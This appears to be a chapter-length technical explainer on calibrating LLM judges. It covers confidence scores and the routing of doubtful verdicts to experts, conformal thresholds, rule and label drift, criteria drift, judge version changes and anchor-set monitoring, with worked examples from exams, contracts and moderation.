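The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If experts review the 40 less confident verdicts, they will find 16 of the 25 errors. If they review 40 at random, they will find about 10.

A second judge also gets 75 verdicts right but attaches 75% confidence to every one. Its ECE is zero, but its scores can't be used to choose which verdicts to review. To measure how well scores separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, the evaluator needs the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.66 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second, which is the same as random guessing.

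A low ECE matters when the threshold depends on costs. If a review costs £3 and an uncorrected error costs £30, a review by a reliable expert pays for itself when the chance of error is above 10%. An evaluator can apply that rule only if 90% confidence means 90% accuracy. A modest set of expert labels can usually correct the confidence scores, for instance by changing the first judge's 95% to 85%, but this does not improve the ranking of verdicts.

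### Three confidence signals

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three ways of getting a confidence score from a judge:

- **Stated confidence:** the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10 along with the verdict.
- **Agreement across runs:** the judge grades the answer five times, and the score is the share of runs that gave the majority verdict.
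- **Token probability:** the score is the probability that the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" when it wrote its verdict.

The paper tested seven open-weight models on the chemistry answers described earlier and on two collections of short science answers, SciEntsBank and Beetle. The AUC and coverage figures below are averages calculated from its results for small and large models.

| Signal | ECE | AUC | Coverage with at most 10% errors |
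|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.61 | 12% |
| Agreement across runs | 0.229 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.61 | 5% |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it has the lowest ECE and needs only one run. Token probability has the highest ECE but ranks errors about as well as stated confidence overall, and slightly better among the larger models on two of the three datasets. Correcting its scale with some expert labels could make it just as useful.

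None of the signals is strong. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ECE of 0.100 and an AUC of 0.668 with stated confidence, so it ranked its errors about as well as the first judge in the example. With errors limited to 5%, only 19.5% of verdicts could be accepted in the study's best run, so experts would still have to grade about four in five answers.

The scores also bunch near the top, with 86% above 0.8 across stated confidence and token probability. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore send almost no verdicts to an expert. Evaluators need to look at the scores a judge produces before setting a threshold.

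*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found that token probability was the worst of the three methods at ranking errors. The study used one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and measured the probability of each label without letting the model reason first, which may explain the difference.

### Five identical mistakes

All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues collected. Confidence measured by agreement between runs therefore averaged 97%, but accuracy was about 74%. Even if every verdict on which the runs disagreed was wrong, about one in six of the unanimous verdicts must have been wrong too.

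Running a judge several times on the same item reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If the judge reads "affiliates" in a contract as excluding subsidiaries, it will probably misread the word the same way in each of five runs.

Another study shows how much expert time this signal can save. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B grade SciEntsBank answers ten times each. They raised the agreement required to accept a verdict from 55% to 95%, or from six matching verdicts out of ten to all ten. The judge used either two labels (correct or incorrect) or five, which included "partially correct" and "irrelevant". The counts below convert the paper's percentages to 1,000 answers.

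| Labels | Agreement required | Accepted | Accuracy of accepted | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 982 | 77.4% | 222 |
| Two | 95% | 856 | 81.1% | 162 |
| Five | 55% | 928 | 59.3% | 378 |
| Five | 95% | 540 | 64.1% | 194 |

With two labels, the stricter threshold sends experts another 126 answers, 60 of them with wrong verdicts. A random 126 of the accepted answers would have included about 28 errors, so the signal is useful. With five labels, the stricter threshold sends another 388 answers, 184 of them with wrong verdicts, compared with about 158 for a random choice. The extra accuracy there takes a lot of expert time, and more than a third of the verdicts still accepted are wrong.

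### Combining the signals

Cong and colleagues got better results by training a classifier on all three signals plus the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, they grouped similarly worded answers and checked how often people had given different labels within a group. They trained the classifier on a tenth of 4,562 SciEntsBank answers and tested it on the rest. Accepting all the judge's verdicts gave 70.4% accuracy. Referring the least confident 40% to an expert raised accuracy on the remainder to about 90%.

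By those figures, the judge was right on only about 41% of the referred answers. Because the verdicts were binary, reversing them would have been more accurate than keeping them. The classifier had evidently learned some of the judge's consistent errors from the human labels, so it was partly grading the answers itself. The ambiguity measure also ignored which question each answer belonged to, so it would count a sentence as ambiguous if it was right for one question and wrong for another.

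A signal that works on one task can fail on another. Rao and Callison-Burch accepted only the most confident quarter of verdicts from Jev, their cheaper classifier. This raised accuracy by 9.8 to 20.2 percentage points on five sets of rated work but by only 1.0 point on the essays by English learners, where confidence was unrelated to the size of the error. This may be partly because many of the essay labels are rounded averages, and no grader can tell from an essay which way its label was rounded.

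### When experts split 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of qualified reviewers would pass a contract clause and 30% would call it a breach, because the policy can be read both ways. The LLM judge passes it. Its confidence could mean the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would agree, which is 70%, or the probability that most reviewers would agree, which should be close to 100% if the judge can reliably predict how reviewers usually read the clause.

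Before measuring calibration, the evaluator has to decide whether a judge's confidence means the probability of matching one expert's label or the probability of matching the majority of experts. When each case has a single expert label, expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration in the first sense. Suppose 70% of experts agree on each of 100 clauses, and the judge gives the majority verdict every time with 95% confidence. It would match about 70 of the labels and appear 25 points overconfident.

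With a threshold of 90%, a judge that correctly reported 70% would send all these clauses to an expert. The expert would pass about 70 and reject about 30, and a different expert would reject a different 30. Nobody would learn much about the policy. Clarifying the policy would be a better use of the experts' time.

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) has the judge predict how experts will split between verdicts instead of giving a single verdict. If the experts split 70/30, a prediction of 70/30 has no error. A prediction of 95/5 is off by 25 percentage points on each verdict, for a total error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2.

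### Where another label is worth buying

A judge's 70/30 prediction can reflect disagreement among experts or the judge's uncertainty about what they think. More labels help only in the second case. Lail separates the two by treating the prediction as if it were a certain number of expert labels, called the *trust* in the prediction. A regression estimates this number from the labels already collected, using features such as how closely a case resembles labelled ones.

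If a prediction of 70/30 is worth five labels, it counts as 3.5 passes and 1.5 breaches. Real labels are simply added to these. The model then splits the total uncertainty in two:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 when everyone would give the same verdict and 0.69 for an even split between two verdicts. $m$ is the predicted split and $p$ is the experts' true split, which is unknown. The first term on the right is the disagreement expected among experts, and $I$ is the judge's uncertainty about $p$. The table applies the formula to two clauses.

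| | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels so far | None | 14 passes, 6 breaches |
| Predicted split | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Ignorance | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Prediction if the next expert passes it | 75/25 | 71/29 |
| Prediction if the next expert calls it a breach | 58/42 | 67/33 |

The clauses would tie if ranked by total uncertainty, but clause A is the better one to review because a label on it would change the prediction far more.

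Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had labelled whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how the labels would split, and the method received between zero and ten of the labels for each pair. It then chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels, which needs no model, removed nearly as much, at 14.3.

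The tie arose because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same trust, equivalent to about five labels, so the ranking mostly followed the label counts. Most exam answers and contracts start with no expert labels, so label counts cannot rank them. For these, the method would depend on recognising unfamiliar cases, which it has not yet been shown to do on real disagreements.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the same study. It averaged above 90 out of 100 on the sentence pairs, although the predictions were about three times further from the human splits than sampling error could explain. When the model predicted how weighted dice would fall, its average confidence was 91 with no description of the dice and below 1 with a weak hint that they were weighted, although its error was almost the same in both cases. Perhaps it assumed that dice with no description were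 fair. A newer model's stated confidence still needs checking against labels.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal* methods set the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen limit on average, however poor the confidence scores are. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, use one called conformal risk control to decide whether to release a model's answer, withhold it or escalate it. Their tests mainly concern factual questions, but the procedure also suits a judge's verdicts. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes $n$ expert-labelled cases and finds the lowest threshold at which

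$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le α$$

where $k$ is the number of wrong verdicts above the threshold and α is the limit. With 200 cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through nine wrong verdicts, since 10/201 is just under 5%.

The argument relies on the new case being drawn in the same way as the 200. It is then equally likely to be any one of the 201 cases. Adding 1 to $k$ allows for the worst possibility, that the new verdict is wrong and is accepted. The expected share of new cases with an accepted wrong verdict is therefore at most 5%.

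The guarantee limits wrong accepted verdicts as a share of all cases. If the limit is 5% and the threshold accepts only half the cases, up to 10% of the accepted verdicts could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that exceeds the limit. It still holds when confidence scores are poor, but the evaluator may then have to send almost every case to experts.

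The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration set. Suppose one contract in ten is a software licence, and the judge's wrong verdicts are accepted without expert review on 20% of licences and 3.3% of other contracts, or 5% overall. If licences rise to four in ten, the overall rate doubles to 10%, even though the judge and threshold are the same.

Answers to the same exam question can cause a similar problem, because a judge that misinterprets one question may mark hundreds of answers wrongly. If the judge will mark answers to new questions, 200 labelled answers to four questions are closer to four independent cases than to 200. Pang and colleagues' version for batches uses the number of batches in place of $n$, so with four batches it could not certify an error rate below 20%.

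Labels from referred cases cannot serve as the calibration set, because experts saw only cases where the LLM judge's confidence was low. The evaluator needs expert labels on a random sample that includes high-confidence verdicts.

### What regulators require of human markers

In England, exam boards cannot use selective grading to leave confident verdicts entirely to a model, because Ofqual bans AI as the sole marker. Ofqual (2024) says it confirmed the ban to boards in September 2023 because marking decisions require human judgement and it was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking".

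Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026, but stated that "our regulatory approach remains the same" in the accompanying notice, which is reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. An exam board could still use an LLM judge's confidence to decide which human marks to re-check.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project that referred low-confidence answers to people and whose marking matched moderated marks more than 91% of the time. The association does not give the share of answers referred, so it is hard to tell from this figure how much expert time the project saved.

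A person required to approve each mark may not judge the work independently. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who were told it came from AI left it 22% further from the right mark than those who were told it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the stated source made no difference.

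Williamson, in a paper for Ofqual quoted by Wonkhe, warns of the same anchoring effect and notes that marking in parallel avoids it. An expert reviewing a referred answer should therefore mark it before seeing the judge's mark. This takes as long as ordinary marking, so any time saved has to come from reviewing fewer answers.

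## When the rules or the expert labels change

The methods so far assume that expert labels stay correct. This assumption fails under *label drift*, when experts would now label some of the same cases differently. Label drift can start in three ways, and each makes different labels wrong.

A published rule change is the easiest to trace. Suppose a bank lowers the largest loan it will make without collateral from £50,000 to £40,000. Labels of "compliant" on unsecured loans between those amounts become wrong that day, and the other labels stay right. Exam boards also change their rules late. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* reports 65 errors in the content of GCSE and A-level question papers in one year. The boards found 37 of them only after the exam, when they can respond by amending the mark scheme.

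Experts can also start interpreting an unchanged rule more strictly or more leniently. Nobody announces this, so there is no cutoff date for the old labels and no list of affected cases. Old labels on borderline cases are the most likely to be wrong.

Finally, experts can form new criteria while they grade. An examiner who notices a new kind of mistake in the thirtieth answer may start deducting a mark for it. The first 29 labels then follow a different standard from the rest, even if the examiner graded all the answers on the same afternoon.

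### A better judge with a lower score

Suppose a new rule reverses 12 of 100 yes-or-no labels. One judge applies the new rule with 95% accuracy, and another still applies the old rule with 95% accuracy. If their errors fall evenly across the cases, they agree with the new labels at the following rates.

| Expected agreement | New-rule judge | Old-rule judge |
|---|---|---|
| 88 unaffected cases | 83.6 | 83.6 |
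| 12 reversed cases, old labels | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| 12 reversed cases, new labels | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| All 100 cases, old labels | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| All 100 cases, new labels | 95.0 | 84.2 |

An evaluator who still uses the old labels would choose the judge that missed the change. In general, if a judge applies the new rule with accuracy $a$ and the change reverses a share $c$ of the labels, its agreement with the old labels is

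$$a - c\,(2a - 1)$$

Even a much worse judge can score higher in this comparison. A judge that applies the old rule with 85% accuracy would score 85% against the old labels, slightly above the new-rule judge's 84%. Under the new rule, only about 77% of the old-rule judge's verdicts are right.

Old labels also make the correction for violation rates wrong. Suppose all 12 reversed cases were violations that the new rule allows, so the true number of violations falls from 40 to 28. The new-rule judge flags about 30 cases. Measured against the old labels, it has a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 95%, so the correction formula changes its flag rate of 30% to an estimated violation rate of 40%, which is the rate under the old rule.

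### Criteria that form while people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one, as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. It then keeps the checks that best match the participant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

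At least five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet only contained "#Nike". The prompt prohibited extracting hashtags but did not cover dropping the symbol and keeping the name.

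Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what the criteria have to cover. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful, but it did not prevent later changes.

Several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. One instead twice gave a thumbs-down to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with previous grades. Such labels would distort calibration because they reflect a standard the grader no longer holds.

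The study was small, and its participants were developers working on an unfamiliar task with no established rubric. Experienced examiners with a tested mark scheme would probably change their criteria less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people adapted them to the outputs and a new model would produce different outputs.

### Refinement or reaction

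A changed criterion may be an improvement, or it may only suit the outputs the expert happened to see. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model breaking it.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found signs of both. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for answers to questions on nutrition or algebra. They wrote the first set after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to it after reading three answers from different models.

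Some of the experts' additions look like real refinements. After reading an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other additions followed the style of the answers. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting before reading the answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods, and might not have done so if all the answers had been in plain paragraphs. One model's criterion followed the answers even more closely, requiring the response to identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, which is how the answers had solved the equation.

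Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is closer to overfitting. Their design cannot separate the two, because everyone working on a prompt read the same three answers. They also did not test whether the later criteria led to more reliable grades. A better test would give different experts different answers to the same prompt. If most of them still added the same criterion, it would probably be a refinement.

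More rounds of grading do not necessarily improve the criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators' standards shifted over three rounds, but the evaluators still treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then review the outputs later if there is time. This keeps one model's style from influencing the first set of criteria. The criteria will still need later changes, since the experts in the study missed things that became clear only from the outputs.

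Experts may also change a label because they have seen a model's label. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an annotator labelled public comments on proposed rules, then read the labels four models had given and revised 21 of the original labels (52.5%). Twelve of the revised labels matched a description one of the models had already used. Some of the changes may have been improvements. In one case, the annotator said a quotation picked out by a model showed that the first label had been too narrow. But copying a model's label raises agreement whether or not the new label is better, which is another reason for experts to label cases before they see the judge's verdicts.

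### Examiners who drift during marking

Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Marking consistency over time*, examined a common but anecdotal belief among senior examiners and exam board staff that A-level marking becomes less accurate as the weeks pass and deadlines approach. They noted that late in the season, supervisors concentrate on the examiners who worry them most, so supervisors could find more errors even if nobody's marking had changed.

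The Cambridge Assessment paper *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* states, citing the 2002 study, that some examiners still drift a little towards leniency or severity under conventional paper marking practices.

The pre-marked "seeds" described earlier can catch this, because senior examiners agree the marks before live marking begins. Rhead and colleagues explain that examiners generally do not know when a seed will appear and mark it without seeing the agreed mark. The exam board WJEC sends seeds throughout the marking period, according to its *Marking quality assurance process*. It can stop an examiner from marking, and it can also adjust that examiner's marks across all or part of the mark range or have a senior examiner re-mark the scripts.

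A single adjustment works poorly if the examiner's severity changed during marking. Suppose an examiner starts out accurate and gradually becomes three marks too harsh. Adding the average error of 1.5 marks to every script would leave the first scripts 1.5 marks too high and the last ones 1.5 too low. The board would need to adjust the marks by date or have the later scripts re-marked.

Drift from year to year is harder to detect. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking consistency on six-mark questions neither improved nor worsened between 2013 and 2017. But each new exam needs new definitive marks, so if senior and ordinary examiners had all become stricter together, they would still have agreed as closely as before.

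*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty when two people review an AI agent over several months. If both become more lenient, the agent appears to improve. The paper recommends having two people rate part of every batch, with at least one rater working on all the batches. This reveals when one rater's standard shifts relative to another's, but not when all the raters' standards shift together.

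Experts have to regrade some old cases to detect a shared shift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate ideas in two waves, with the same control ideas in both. If someone rated the control ideas half a point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted half a point from that person's other second-wave ratings.

Subtracting one number works only if the shift is the same for every kind of judgment, and it may not be. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, reviewers differed in severity on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether an event had occurred, such as the video freezing. Changes over time may well follow the same pattern, so exam boards and platforms should first check the criteria that involve questions of degree.

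### Keeping the rule with the label

The easiest remedy is to store each label with its date, the expert's reason and the version of the rules the expert used. Without this record, a rule change can look like a fault in the system under test. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an LLM judge for a search system, reports that scores can shift when the policy changes even if the search system does not. Versioned policies let the team attribute such shifts to the new definitions.

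Im kept the labelling guideline for the customer-service conversations under version control. One amendment affected seven of the 120 labelled conversations, and each change has a written justification. Both annotators' original labels remain available, so anyone can check how much the amendment changed the results. In their reporting checklist, Chehbouni and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and how they plan to maintain or retire an evaluation that changes over time.

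If experts record the facts behind a label, relabelling can require almost no work. If the bank's labels include the loan amount and whether there was collateral, a program can apply the new £40,000 limit to every old case. This does not work for a change that needs judgment, such as a new exception for customers in "serious hardship", unless the experts happened to record the relevant facts.

### Relabelling only the affected cases

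In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind RedNote, tested a moderation system called CaseLaw. When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in its library of 40,000 posts and leave the models and prompts unchanged. To judge a new post, CaseLaw condenses it into key quotations and a short summary, then finds the 16 most similar posts in the library. Each one that is similar enough counts as one vote for its own label.

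The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A revised policy then added four exemptions, including one for legal information that does not refer to real events or public controversies. The revision changed 10,000 labels. The table shows recall, the share of posts at each level that a method identified correctly, averaged over the four levels.

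| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with updated labels | 84% | 83% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier with retrieved examples | 79% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77% | 66% |
| Model with examples that keep their old labels | 65% | 54% |
| Model with the policy and no examples | 50% | 46% |

CaseLaw lost almost no accuracy, while the method that kept the old examples lost 11 points. The two methods started with the same library, but one counts votes and the other has a language model read the examples, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference. Running CaseLaw with the old labels would have been a fairer comparison. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned little of the new policy. If it had learned none of it, its recall would have fallen to roughly 63%.

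The experiment also skips the hardest part of relabelling, finding the affected cases. Moderators had recorded for every post whether an exemption applied, so the team already knew which labels to change. In normal operation, Lu and colleagues would search the library for posts that resemble a few examples or contain relevant keywords, then have moderators check the results. They do not report how much work this takes or how many affected posts it misses. Keywords would probably be little help with the exemption for factual discussion of a specific individual.

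An evaluator can estimate how many wrong labels a search missed by having experts relabel a random sample of the cases it didn't return. Suppose a search of 10,000 labelled cases returns 1,500, and experts change the labels on 1,100 of them. The experts then relabel 300 of the remaining 8,500 at random and change three. That suggests about 85 wrong labels remain, with a 95% interval from roughly 20 to 250. This takes 1,800 expert labels, compared with 10,000 to relabel every case.

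Disagreements between the judge and the old labels can also help find labels that need changing. *SAGE* reports that a calibrated judge often found evidence that the human labellers had overlooked. But if experts recheck only the disagreements, every correction they make raises the judge's score, and they never correct labels that are wrong in the same way as the judge's verdicts. The random sample should therefore include cases where the judge and the label agree.

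When experts gradually change how they read a rule, its text stays the same, so the evaluator can't search for a change in wording and has to get a random sample of old cases regraded. If few labels change, the old set is still usable. If many change without a clear pattern, building a new set may take less work than repairing the old one.

### One guideline for raters and judge

A rule change can also cause disagreement if human raters get the new text and the judge keeps the old one. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix handles this for short messages that explain why it recommends a title. The company's experts write a guideline that human raters use to label the messages and that also provides the starting rubrics for the LLM judges. When reviewers keep finding a problem that the criteria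 do not cover, the experts revise the guideline and the team retunes the affected judges. One such problem involved messages comparing stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

This process needs 900 or more human ratings a week, because at least three people rate each of about 300 messages. Netflix also needed roughly 900 labelled messages to start with. During a five-week trial, the judge's agreement with the majority label stayed within the range set by the human raters, so the automatic retuning never started. Kong and colleagues therefore have no live results comparing the judge before and after retuning.

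Revising the shared guideline also does not change existing labels. Netflix tunes its judges to match human labels, so labels made under the old guideline could move a judge's rubric back towards the old rule. Kong and colleagues do not describe relabelling the old cases. Without relabelling, a shared guideline keeps future labels consistent with the judge's starting rubric but does not make the old benchmark valid.

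Updating the judge's guideline may take only a few labels. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had language models mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other items in medical abstracts. They revised the guidelines with a loop like those described earlier, using only ten labelled documents. The revised guidelines improved results on 100 other documents, although they still see substantial room for improvement. The reference labels stayed the same, so the method has yet to be tested on a real rule change.

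### When relabelling is impractical

In the Spotify paper *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out that relabelling old data after a guideline changes is often impractical. One advantage they see in putting the policy in a language model's prompt is that moderators can change the text without building a new training set. They also warn that prompt changes are hard to track, so evaluators should record the prompt version with each verdict, just as they record the rule version with each label.

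An LLM judge may give the same verdicts even after its prompt changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing the meaning of a criterion reversed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another. An evaluator who changes the prompt still needs some new expert labels to check whether the judge's verdicts reflect the change.

A small number of expert-labeled cases can be enough to tell which rule a judge is applying. On 20 cases that the new rule reverses, a judge that applies it with 95% accuracy should get about 19 right, and one that still applies the old rule with the same accuracy should get about one right. Experts should also label some similar cases that the new rule leaves unchanged, in case the judge applies an exemption too broadly.

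After a rule change, the old labels on unaffected cases are still useful. Suppose the change affects 12% of cases, and the judge agrees with 95% of the old labels on unaffected cases and 17 of 20 new labels (85%) on affected ones. Its estimated overall agreement is 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 85%, or about 94%. With only 20 new labels, the 85% is imprecise, but an error of ten points there would change the overall figure by only 1.2 points.

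## When the judge or the cases change

A calibration can stop working even if the rules and expert labels are still correct, because the judge has changed (a new model version or prompt) or the mix of cases has shifted. The usual check for a judge change is to have the judge periodically re-score an *anchor set*, a fixed set of expert-labelled cases. Case shift needs other checks, because the anchor set stays the same when the incoming cases change.

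### Five new versions of the same judges

Sunkavalli's essay audit included five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from one provider. Both models in a pair marked the same 977 ENEM essays on a 1,000-point scale. A negative change in the table means the newer model was harsher.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average mark | QWK with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
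| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no pattern. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next.

QWK clearly moved in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would change while QWK stayed the same. The exception was Llama, which fell 71 points, from about 30 above the human marks to about 40 below them. It was about as far from the human marks as before, so anyone who tracked only QWK would have missed the drop.

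If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, its results would appear to fall by 133 points even if the writing was just as good. Fitting a separate offset for each version on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, though any single correction would usually be within 13 points of the right one.

To detect a change, both versions can mark the same anchor essays, and a paired test can check whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. With 20 essays, the test's *power* (its probability of detecting a change) was at least 0.86 for four of the five changes. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, needed about 100 essays. The differences between two versions' marks for the same essay had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on which versions were compared. Even at 47, the average over 20 essays has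 a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point change is less than two standard errors. Each mark was the average of three readings, and the test would need more essays with single readings.

The paired test doesn't use expert labels, which are needed only to find out which version is closer to the experts and to fit a new correction. It does need the old version's marks, so an evaluator should store them while that version is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after the provider classed it as a legacy model, and discovered this through a routine check that sent 12 fixed essays to every judge.

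### Changes that an average can miss

Sunkavalli used models hosted on one platform, so the differences could come from the models or from the software that runs them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by using fixed copies of open-weight models. The models scored 348 machine learning research proposals that human reviewers had already rated.

Qwen 3.6 was, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. An offset can largely correct that difference, but not the disagreements about individual proposals.

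On ordinary proposals, Gemma 4 was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3. But it was 0.80 stricter on the third that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. This is probably an improvement, because Gemma 3 hardly separated sound proposals from flawed ones. A change in the judge is a reason to recalibrate it, but not necessarily to go back to the old version.

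Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It was also more lenient on average than the previous version, so a team that looked only at averages might have subtracted a constant from its scores and kept using it. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and rewording the prompt restored some of the spread. On 48 pieces of code, its scores still separated good work from bad. The anchors therefore need to be the same kind of work that the judge will grade.

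The Mistral update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but rescoring everything with an unchanged version would have replaced about 45% on average.

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 judge calls and asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the scores fall on one value, or does the judge barely separate good anchors from flawed ones? If so, the team should not use the new version.
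2. Does the ranking change more than it does when one version scores the anchors twice? If so, the team should re-score existing work or keep the old version.
3. Do the versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark? If so, the team should recalibrate.

They settled the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then tried them on an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check correctly indicated that recalibration was needed but underestimated the change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, where 12.5% of proposals changed sides, and 0.73 stricter on the other proposals, where 33% did. With Gemma, the anchors had overestimated the change (0.30 on the anchors against 0.11 on the other proposals). Half the anchors were picked for being clearly sound or clearly flawed, so a random sample of ordinary work would probably give a better estimate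 of how much a judge has changed.

Some updates make little difference to accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on sets of human preferences. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points across nine comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same verdicts. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) had Gemini classify 12 maths tasks by how much thinking they demand. Its total was seven correct both before and after an update from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash, but three correct answers had become wrong and three wrong ones had become right. With so few tasks, ordinary variation between runs could explain this, but it still shows why an evaluator should compare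 the verdicts case by case.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse system

Suppose an LLM judge scores a company's customer-service assistant every day, and the average score falls. The assistant may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses two monitors to tell these apart. One looks for falling scores on the assistant's new answers. The other looks for changes in the judge, as follows:

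1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 answers with human scores as anchors.
2. The original judge scores all the anchors, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. After every five new answers from the assistant, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random.
4. A program compares the gap on that anchor with the recorded average and updates a running measure of the evidence.
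5. When the evidence reaches a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

The anchors and their human scores never change, so a worse assistant cannot affect them. Only a change in the judge can.

Scores run from 0 to 1. If the current judge gives an anchor $y_i$ and the human score is $h$, the rescaled gap is

$$g_i = \frac{y_i - h + 1}{2}$$

which is 0.5 when they agree and lower when the judge is harsher. The evidence then grows like the winnings of a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting that the judge has become harsher:

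$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + λ_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\bigr)$$

Here $q_0$ is the original judge's average rescaled gap, and $λ_i$ is the size of the bet. The bet depends only on earlier results, and its cap keeps the winnings from falling below zero. Another gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using the same formula with the sign inside the inner brackets reversed.

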